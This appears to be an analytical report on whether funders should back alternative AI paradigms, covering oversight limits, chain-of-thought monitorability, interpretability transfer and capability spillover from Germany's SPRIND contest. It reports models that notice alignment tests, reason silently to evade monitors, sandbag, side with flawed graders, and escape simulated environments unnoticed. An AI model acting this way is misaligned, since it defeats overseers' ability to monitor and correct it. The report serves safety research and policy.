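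Overseeing a stronger system is much harder when that system is trying to get past the overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied this contest in several games. It rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points in 11 games. At a gap of that size, it estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. An overseer that can follow an argument may therefore still be poor at checking software.

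A system built on a different paradigm could make up for some of this weakness by making different mistakes. In their study of model similarity, Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model gained more from a weak model's labels when the two made different mistakes. Suppose a mainstream reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions in general, but only 20% of those a mainstream agent attempts, because the two share blind spots. A weaker reviewer that catches 50% of both would stop more of that agent's harmful actions. However, Goel and colleagues studied only mainstream models, so nobody knows how large a gap in ability a change of paradigm could offset.

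The system that checks AI agents also has to keep up with them. If agents improve twice as fast as the checker, a gap that is tolerable this year may be too wide in two years, so a single grant won't be enough. The agents' operator also has to act on the problems the checker flags, even when that delays profitable work.

### Jobs where proof matters more than ability

A lag hardly matters in some jobs because their requirements stay the same. Software that keeps trains a safe distance apart, for example, doesn't get worse when frontier models improve at other tasks. A lagging paradigm could win such work if engineers can specify safe behaviour precisely, and if buyers or regulators require a proof of safety that mainstream systems can't provide.

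The last condition is the least certain. Before choosing a specialised AI team, ARIA called off its search because it expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary skills soon. It now wants its tools to cover hardware and systems of cooperating agents as well as software. If an ordinary language model can write the train software and its proof, the railway needs a good specification and a proof checker, but not a new paradigm.

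The opportunity for another paradigm is in systems that have to perceive and decide while they run, such as the drones in DARPA's ANSR programme, because it is hard to prove anything useful about conventional networks. If another paradigm succeeded there, it would make the drones safer and perhaps harder for a misaligned AI to hijack, but it would not change the aims of frontier agents used elsewhere.

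### A successor if progress stalls

An alternative could also take over if the main method stopped improving, but there is little sign of that. OpenAI's figures show that pretraining has not plateaued, and Raschka expects the large developers to keep investing in it.

A stall in pretraining might not be enough to give an alternative paradigm its chance. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models scored much the same from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while post-training and the shift to reasoning models produced most of the company's progress. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An alternative would get its chance only if post-training also stopped yielding gains.

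A new paradigm might become competitive sooner in areas that mainstream training neglects. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings.

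Of the four uses, this one protects least against misalignment. The alternative would become useful once mainstream systems had stopped getting more capable, when the danger from them would be growing least. People would also adopt it because it was more capable, whether or not it was safer. Neural networks replaced symbolic AI because they could do more.

### What speed limits would change

In late November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed ways to slow frontier AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

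In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a pause but wants a law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI is used to improve AI. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors, and the government could block training runs or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

The power to block models matters more to a lagging alternative than the waiting period does. If that power raised the chance of a halt from 20% to 40%, every figure in the table would double. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is only 3% of a five-year catch-up. Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

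Lifland wants a slowdown lasting many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. It would most help alternatives that take years to develop. In the table, moving from the fragile halt to the sturdy one makes a five-year project about ten times as valuable, but raises the value of a one-year project by only 60%. However, a long slowdown would give researchers time to fix the mainstream method. If they cut its risk from 40% to 15%, the alternative would reduce risk by five percentage points instead of 30, and the five-year project in the bottom row would be worth 0.13 points instead of 0.8.

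The choice of metric could matter as much as the length of the delay. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a basis for comparing developers' models. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), stresses that perplexity measures only pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a cap on perplexity would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

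Such a cap could favour the wrong paradigm. Scientist AI's only job is prediction, so the cap would limit its main ability. A mainstream agent at the same limit could keep improving through reinforcement learning, the training stage most likely to teach it to please its grader. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements too, and a limit based on how well people can monitor a system would suit alternatives better. If developers could show that a different kind of system was easier to monitor, regulators might let it exceed a limit that still applied to mainstream systems. The alternative would then have customers without a ban on its competitors.

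### Should the money go to mainstream safety instead?

Many people would rather spend the money on making mainstream systems safer. That work can pay off without a halt, and other developers can copy it. Amodei argues that safety methods spread through the industry once a company publishes them, and that a leading company has the most influence over the others. He has an interest in this argument because he runs such a company, but it is plausible. A better way to train today's agents could benefit their users within months, but improving an alternative that nobody uses would not.

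In the invented example, suppose the same money spent on mainstream safety would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. That spending would be worth more than six times as much as the five-year alternative under a fragile halt, but less than half as much as the one-year alternative. A funder with no credible way to catch up quickly should usually choose mainstream safety, or an alternative that can work as a checker in the meantime.

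But mainstream safety work may fail in exactly the cases the hedge is for. If training with imperfect graders gives capable agents lasting wrong aims whatever developers do, another grant for better graders will achieve little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough, and calls even the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". Lifland doesn't expect researchers to learn in the next year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

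Mainstream developers have reason to pay for safety work on the systems they sell, and much less reason to pay for a replacement. A public grant may therefore add more to a neglected alternative than a comparison of the fields' total value would suggest. But independent researchers who study mainstream systems need money too, and some of them ask questions that developers would rather avoid.

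## What safety knowledge would be lost by leaving the transformer?

Safety research on mainstream models has produced tests, training methods and monitoring tools that might not work on a new paradigm. How much would be lost in a switch depends on what each method requires of a system. A test that records what a system does requires very little. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and some new designs wouldn't.

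| Safety method | What it requires of the system | Dependence on today's models |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | It can attempt the same tasks | Little |
| Training methods and deliberately misaligned test models | It learns in a similar way | Some |
| Tools that read internal activity | Its internal activity has a similar form | More |
| Monitoring written reasoning | It has to write in order to solve hard problems | Most |

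### Tests and training experiments

In a behavioural test, researchers give a system a task and record what it does. They don't need to know how the system works, so they could run today's tests for cheating or blackmail on a state-space model without changing them. A few tests would be pointless for some systems. For instance, Scientist AI's predictor takes no actions, so there would be no reason to test it for blackmail unless someone had built an agent around it.

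Scores on a safety test might not mean the same thing for a different kind of system. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. Researchers trust it because they have compared its scores with how those models behave in conversation. They would have to repeat the comparison for the new system, and they might find that the scores don't predict its behavior at all.

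Behavioural tests are also becoming less informative about mainstream models, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

Researchers also learn by making models misaligned on purpose. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research rewarded gpt-oss-120b for cheating and found that it sided more with its grader. Developers of another architecture could repeat the experiment with the same tasks and flawed grader, but they wouldn't know the result in advance. If a paradigm dropped rewards from graders altogether, as Scientist AI would, much of what researchers have learned about graders would no longer be useful, but many of the reasons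 for needing that knowledge would also disappear.

Some alignment researchers argue on these grounds that most research on language models would remain useful even if the first AI able to take over were a very different system. They add that language models will probably help build whatever comes next. A well-aligned language model could monitor the new system and rerun old experiments on it, while a misaligned one could sabotage the work.

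However, another kind of system might generalise differently. Rewarding a language model for cheating on programming tasks might make it dishonest in other areas, while another system might learn only to cheat at programming. Researchers could still run the experiment on the new system, but they would learn less about how it goes wrong in practice. Systems trained on the same world might still form similar concepts, and the comparisons of Mamba with small transformers tentatively support this.

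The argument is convincing for questions, software and experimental designs, which make up much of what any field knows, but weaker for results. It also assumes that the new system isn't vastly more capable than people and that developers can train it to do specific things, which leaves out the most dangerous cases.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Its tools depend more on architecture, but researchers have already carried several over from transformers to recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design.

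One of these tools, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity, h. To find the numbers, the researchers averaged the activity over answers that showed some behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and subtracted the average over answers that showed the opposite:

steering vector = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite behaviour)

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. Steering the recurrent models through their fixed-size memory also worked. Another tool, which reads a model's provisional guess at the next token from its middle layers, worked on both recurrent designs.

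The last experiment is the most relevant to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, on easy questions with Alice, and checked whether it could find the right answers to hard questions with Bob. They also tested whether a detector could notice the switch to Bob. The scores below are for one simple kind of probe, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

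| Task | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right answer when the model gives a wrong one | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Noticing that the model has switched to wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Neither architecture was clearly easier to interpret. But these models had only about three billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers themselves. They also didn't try tools that trace circuits, the chains of internal steps that produce a behaviour.

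Researchers have since adapted more tools to recurrent models, including some circuit analysis and methods for editing stored facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that these adaptations have had varying success, and that how to trace cause and effect through successive updates of a recurrent memory remains an open question. Tracing is harder in a hybrid such as Kimi K3, because a fact can reach a later token through the memory or through an attention layer, and a researcher who blocks one route may miss the other.

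Interpretability methods need bigger changes to work on diffusion models. Many studies measure a model's behaviour by its next token, for example by checking whether it is about to answer a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so researchers have no single next token to examine.

Staying with transformers doesn't avoid this work entirely. Many transformers now have layers with many small subnetworks, called "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If a researcher changes the activity in one layer, later routers may choose different experts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that outsiders don't know whether the latest techniques work on leading labs' unpublished architectures.

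A new architecture could even be easier to understand. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes an older image model, InceptionV1, where researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary design improvements, they could easily interpret 99–100% of them, with no change in the model's size or training data. The designers made these changes to improve learning, and the gain in interpretability was accidental.

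There is also less knowledge to lose than the volume of research suggests. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to monitor models and investigate incidents, but fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

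Barez and colleagues add that the field has barely tested its assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. All this weakens familiarity as a reason to keep transformers, but it gives little reason to leave them, since researchers would usually know even less about the replacement at first.

### The reasoning that models write down

Mainstream models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text and look for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a test result. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is especially useful evidence because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*,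 much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, comes from reading this reasoning.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On sufficiently hard problems, some of the work therefore has to pass through the text, although nothing guarantees that the text is a complete or faithful record of it.

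Some designs remove this need by feeding the model's internal activity back into it instead of a word, because that activity can carry far more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 128,000 bits. A model that passed such lists to itself could reason for a long time without producing any text a person could read.

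An architecture other than the transformer may still reason in readable text. Mamba's memory is internal, but it updates in a restricted way so that training can process many tokens in parallel. That restriction also limits how many successive steps the memory can perform alone, so Mamba probably has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, much as a transformer does. A developer can also make a transformer run the same layers many times before it produces a token, which hides more of its reasoning. Funders should therefore ask how much reasoning a system can do between written tokens, whether or not it is a transformer.

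In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, warned in a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that the opportunity to make models safer by reading their reasoning is fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift from ordinary language, and training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. New architectures could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. The statement asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to consider this when deciding how to train and release them.

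Mainstream models have since become harder to monitor. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Recent models were also better at keeping certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

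In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its full designs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from architecture and how much from training.

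Monitors that check only a model's actions are a poor substitute. In the least protected of AISI's simulated test environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

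In 2025, readable reasoning was a strong argument for staying with mainstream models. If their reasoning keeps getting less readable, an alternative that has to show its reasoning could become easier to oversee. Scientist AI might partly meet that requirement, since its Explainer proposes statements that people can read.

### Dividing a small field

Few people work on AI safety, so each extra paradigm divides their effort. How badly depends on how much of their work transfers. Suppose a share s of the safety work for one paradigm applies to all of them, and researchers must redo the rest for each. Supporting k paradigms then takes this much work, compared with supporting one:

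relative work = s + k(1 − s)

With 100 researchers, each paradigm gets as much useful safety work as the following number of researchers would provide if there were only one paradigm:

| Share of work that transfers | Two paradigms | Five paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83 | 56 |
| 30% | 59 | 26 |

Adding a second paradigm takes fairly little extra safety work if most existing work transfers, but five paradigms with little in common would leave each one badly neglected. The example is too pessimistic in assuming a fixed number of researchers. A new organisation such as LawZero may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on safety. AI agents can also do much of the work of repeating experiments, though people still have to notice when an old test no longer measures what it used to.

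Computing adds to the cost. Barez and colleagues note that training one tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of chip time for a model with nine billion parameters. At an assumed $3 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $15,000, so for small experimental models, researchers' time is probably scarcer than computing. These methods are still impractical for frontier models.

Existing safety work tends to transfer less well to systems that differ more from the mainstream. A state-space model trained in the usual way can reuse most of that work, but it probably shares the mainstream's wrong aims. Scientist AI, which changes the objective, may offer a better trade-off because it could keep the transformer, in which case many of the tools for reading internal activity might still work. Changing the objective already looked like the better protection against misalignment, and it may also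 preserve more safety knowledge than changing the architecture.

### What a funder could require

A funder could make readable reasoning a condition of support. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), an AISI report informed by interviews with 25 experts, recommends that developers track changes in the properties that oversight depends on and design systems to preserve them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) likewise argues that more capable AI must still be AI that people can scrutinise. A grant could require each team to report the hardest problems its system can solve without writing out its reasoning, and later payments could depend on the result.

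Contests that reward efficiency need such a condition most. Writing out reasoning uses a lot of computing, so a team that promised a tenfold cut in energy consumption in Germany's contest could get part of the way there by having its model reason internally instead. The judges might then count this as a technical advance, even though it made the model harder to oversee.

A funder could also reserve part of each award, say a tenth, for safety tools. A tenth of the largest possible award in the German contest is €2.65 million, enough for a small team. A tenth of DARPA's largest CLARA award is $200,000, which might pay for one researcher for a year. Funders of small projects would do better to pay one group to build tools for all the projects.

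Teams could also be required to train a transformer on the same data as their new system and give independent researchers access to both. Paulo and colleagues could make a fair comparison because two such models already existed. A matched pair would also let researchers test directly whether architecture changes how models cheat.

Funders would have to carefully word the condition about reasoning. If they reward teams for reasoning that looks honest, the teams may train their systems to write reassuring text, which is the danger the 2025 statement described. A better test is to delete or alter part of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the system probably did that part of the work outside the written reasoning.

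## Does public money for new architectures speed up dangerous capabilities?

Even small public grants can speed up dangerous capabilities, because richer developers can use whatever the funded researchers discover. Capability spillover is progress in what AI can do that comes from work funded for another purpose, such as safety. The danger is greatest when a funder asks for a far more efficient system without asking for a safer one, and Germany's contest for new kinds of AI comes close to doing that.

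### A contest to leapfrog the leaders

SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) presents the contest as the start of a five-to-seven-year effort to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese models. SPRIND's *1st stage of the Challenge* lists industry, healthcare, public administration and security as the sectors at risk. Neither document gives shared failure modes as a reason to seek a new paradigm.

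The €125 million comes in three stages, and a jury cuts the number of teams after each of the first two. The milestones below come from SPRIND's slides for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026). A scaling law describes how a system improves as developers add computing power or data.

| Stage ends | Teams | Maximum per team | Total | Some of the milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | First evidence for the idea, such as a paper |
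| October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | First "technical secrets", giving a 5–10-fold improvement on relevant measures |
| July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | A working prototype and clear scaling laws |

The slides rule out copies of existing models, ordinary fine-tuning for one subject, plans that rely mainly on size, and small efficiency gains. A tenfold gain in data or energy efficiency is one way to qualify. SPRIND therefore funds the improvements that competitors would gain most from copying.

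SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the teams: Aionic Labs, UMA, Weight Space Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs, Feyer and Ontic Labs. The other two are working in secret for now. SPRIND mostly describes the work without saying which team is doing it, but Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, describes what Ontic Labs and Feyer are building. The last column below is a judgement about what other developers could gain.

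| Work | Team, where known | What could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting physical motion, for robots | Ontic Labs | More capable robots, but probably not better chatbots |
| Designing industrial hardware | Feyer | Automated engineering, including of harmful devices |
| Analysing live measurements from machines | – | Probably little |
| Learning continuously during use | – | An ability that almost any AI agent could use |
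| Automating scientific discovery | – | Faster research, possibly including AI research |
| Training a model on other networks' weights | Probably Weight Space Labs | Cheaper language models |

Continuous learning could also make safety tests less useful, because a system that passes before release may behave differently a month later. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme faced the same problem in vehicles. The TWIML AI Podcast episode *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* discusses why training on weights could greatly reduce the cost of developing specialised models.

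### No safety test for entry

SPRIND's jury judges applications on the approach, the work plan, the team and economic viability. Safety isn't a criterion, and it doesn't appear among the milestones on the slides. The application form, SPRIND's *Participate in the Challenge*, mentions "safety/alignment" once, as an example of a frontier a team might work on. Its question about research risks concerns which parts of the system are still unproven. Applicants must submit a declaration on Russian sanctions, but they don't have to submit a safety plan or an assessment of misuse.

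The call for submissions and the teams' contracts contain the binding terms and could impose further duties. European AI law applies to the teams anyway. But a team could evidently win a place without explaining how its system might go wrong or how people would oversee it.

Some jurors care about these questions. Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, says in SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years* that developers should accept evaluations they didn't design and attacks by independent testers. She would count verifiable alignment as a breakthrough, but she would also count a cheaper route to today's capabilities. Andreas Köpf, an AI engineer, hopes for provably correct models, but his first example of a breakthrough in SPRIND's *We are on the brink of an era* is a system that builds a better version of itself "in a controlled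 and observable way". Such a system would be among the most dangerous things a team could build if the control failed.

### Other governments in the race

The United States has a similar motive. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in new paradigms that would advance AI's capabilities and keep America in the lead. It called for research on interpretability and control separately, so a new paradigm could qualify for support without being easier to control.

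The city of Beijing backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, criticises large language models and wants systems that learn many tasks from little data, as a child does. He has compared the importance of general AI to that of China's Cold War nuclear and satellite programmes. His approach is a real alternative to large language models, but a system that learned as much as a leading model from far less data would also be easier for others to build.

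The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers its winner up to 2.5% of Europe's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists commitments to comply with the EU's AI Act, practise open science and give the community broad access to the resulting models. The programme has an explicit legal condition that SPRIND's published criteria lack, but its openness would spread any gain in capability faster.

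Governments are putting money into AI because they fear falling behind, as they did in the 1980s. This time some of the money is going to less common methods, which is better for diversity. But a government that wants to overtake its rivals has little reason to prefer a safe system that is slower or less capable.

### What a 2.5-fold gain does

In its launch post for Kimi K3, Moonshot reports that the model turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Moonshot attributes the gain to changes to the architecture together with better training methods and data, so the architecture alone probably contributed less.

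If a new architecture did provide the whole 2.5-fold gain, every developer that adopted it could treat the gain as extra computing power. The table assumes each developer spends its entire budget on training, and the leading developer's budget is invented.

| Developer | Budget | Cost of the same result before the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SPRIND team in the first stage | €3 million | €7.5 million |
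| SPRIND winner that has raised €1 billion | €1 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Leading developer | €5 billion | €12.5 billion |

The small team that made the discovery gains the equivalent of €4.5 million, while the leading developer gains €7.5 billion. Publishing a discovery can therefore strengthen the systems that a hedge is supposed to protect against.

A published gain also lets more people reach a given capability. If a model that can help design a virus costs €100 million to train, a 2.5-fold gain cuts the cost to €40 million, and anyone with a budget between those figures can now afford one. Releasing a model's weights spreads the capability further, since users don't have to pay for training at all. Moonshot released K3's weights, along with code for running its unusual layers.

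Society has some time to prepare between the first expensive demonstration of a capability and the point when many people can afford it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, the former OpenAI board member calls this time an adaptation buffer. If training kept getting more efficient at the pace Patel and Han found for small models (about 44-fold in six years), the cost of a capability would fall from €1 billion to €10 million in about 7.3 years, even without cheaper chips. An additional 2.5-fold efficiency gain at the start would shorten this to about 5.8 years, leaving hospitals, software companies and governments almost 18 months less to prepare.

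A more efficient model isn't necessarily better behaved. Moonshot warns that its K3 model can be too proactive and "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf", which it attributes to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. A new architecture made that training more efficient but didn't fix this behaviour.

### Are the sums too small to matter?

SPRIND's budget is tiny beside private investment. SPRIND points to three young European companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, that recently raised about $2.75 billion between them, roughly 20 times the budget of the whole contest. The objection would be right if public money mattered only for the computing power it bought.

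But a good idea can be cheap to test and worth copying. Mamba, for example, came from two academics, and NVIDIA now builds on it.

SPRIND also hopes to attract much more money than it spends. Johannes Otterbach, who helped to start the contest, says in SPRIND's *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table* that success would mean three teams on a credible path to raising about €1 billion each. The total of about €3 billion would be 24 times the contest's budget, and The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026) notes that it would have to come from outside investors. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to conventional AI companies, in which case the contest would change the direction of AI development more than its speed.

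A rough calculation suggests how much a small contest could speed up leading developers. Suppose chips and better methods together give these developers five times as much effective computing power each year. A sudden 2.5-fold gain would then put them about seven months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If the contest had a one in 20 chance of producing such a gain, and they could all use it, the contest would advance the frontier by about ten days on average. The advantage would last only until the developers would have found the same method themselves.

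The one-in-20 figure and the growth rate are both guesses, but a successful contest could easily cancel out the two or three days of delay that Lifland expects from Anthropic's postponed training run.

### Should some paradigms stay unpublished?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would prefer that funders not support certain paradigms, or at least not publish the results. Their case is strongest for methods that need much less computing power, because governments may have to restrict or halt dangerous AI development, and large collections of chips are easier to find than ideas.

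Europe's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a new architecture made training 2.5 times as efficient, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Regulators can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks and could lower it, but they would first have to learn about the gain. A thousandfold gain would be much worse, because it could let groups outside any agreement between large companies train dangerous models.

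However, withholding public money delays an idea only if few others would fund it. The Next Web lists state-space models, diffusion language models and neurosymbolic systems among the directions for the German contest, and researchers elsewhere are already developing all three in public. It also lists JEPA, which trains a model to predict an internal summary of missing data instead of the data itself. Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA, co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. If Germany refused to fund such work, the delay would probably be very small.

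Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't adapt interpretability tools to an architecture they have never seen, and a company that alone knew a much better method could gain dangerous power over everyone else. Funders also rarely know in advance which ideas will be dangerous. The case for secrecy is therefore good for a rare, large advance that few people know about, but weak for most of what these programmes fund.

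Teams can meet SPRIND's first-stage milestones by publishing evidence that their idea works, which may be all a rich competitor needs to start its own project. Later stages require them to develop technical secrets, which slows copying but can also prevent independent safety researchers from examining the system.

### Choosing work that is safe to copy

A public funder can choose among new paradigms by asking what would happen if the leading AI companies copied the result. Copying a layer that needs less compute would give them more capable models with much the same aims, while copying a good guardrail or a way to verify a system's behaviour would probably make their products safer.

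The distinction isn't perfect. Researchers worried about safety helped develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful and profitable. ARIA's proof tools could have a similar effect if AI companies use them in training, as ARIA hopes. DARPA asks CLARA's teams to release their software as open source, which seems reasonable for small, specialised systems but would be riskier for a general method of training powerful agents.

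Even so, funders can address the question. ARIA attached strict security and governance conditions to its cancelled £18 million institution. SPRIND hopes to create companies that could raise 50 times as much, but its published criteria contain no similar conditions.

### What to exclude, what to publish, when to stop

SPRIND could extend its list of exclusions to projects whose main promise is to make general-purpose models cheaper to train or run. Such a project could still qualify if the team showed that its system was also easier to oversee or less likely to learn the wrong aims. Work on systems that improve themselves deserves stricter treatment, with security and outside testing agreed before funding begins. These rules would turn away some useful research and might lose Germany a commercial opportunity, so a funder that mainly wants competitive companies is unlikely to adopt them on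 its own.

Publication rules could require teams to publish test results and failures and give vetted researchers access to the model, but withhold training details that would make other systems much more capable. SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) already requires teams to check whether their results need legal protection before they publish. A security review could happen at the same time.

Another SPRIND rule could work against caution. If a team neither uses its results commercially nor markets them, the agency can require it to license them to others on fair terms. The rule is meant to keep useful inventions from going to waste, but it might also apply to a team that shelved a system because it was too dangerous. SPRIND doesn't have to use this power, and an explicit safety exception would make clear that such a team is exempt.

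After each stage of the contest, the jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or leave. About three-quarters of the money will still be unspent when the jury first decides in February 2027. It could refuse further money to a team whose system had gained a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, or had become too hard to monitor. SPRIND says it generally cannot amend its contracts, so binding conditions would be easier to write into the next contest than to add to this one.

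A team may continue its project after losing its grant, because SPRIND encourages teams to raise private money throughout the contest and takes no shares in them. A funder who wants safety conditions to last has to put them in the original contract. SPRIND already requires anyone who buys a team's results to take over the relevant contractual duties, and it can oppose a sale on security grounds. A duty to allow outside testing could pass to the new owner in the same way.
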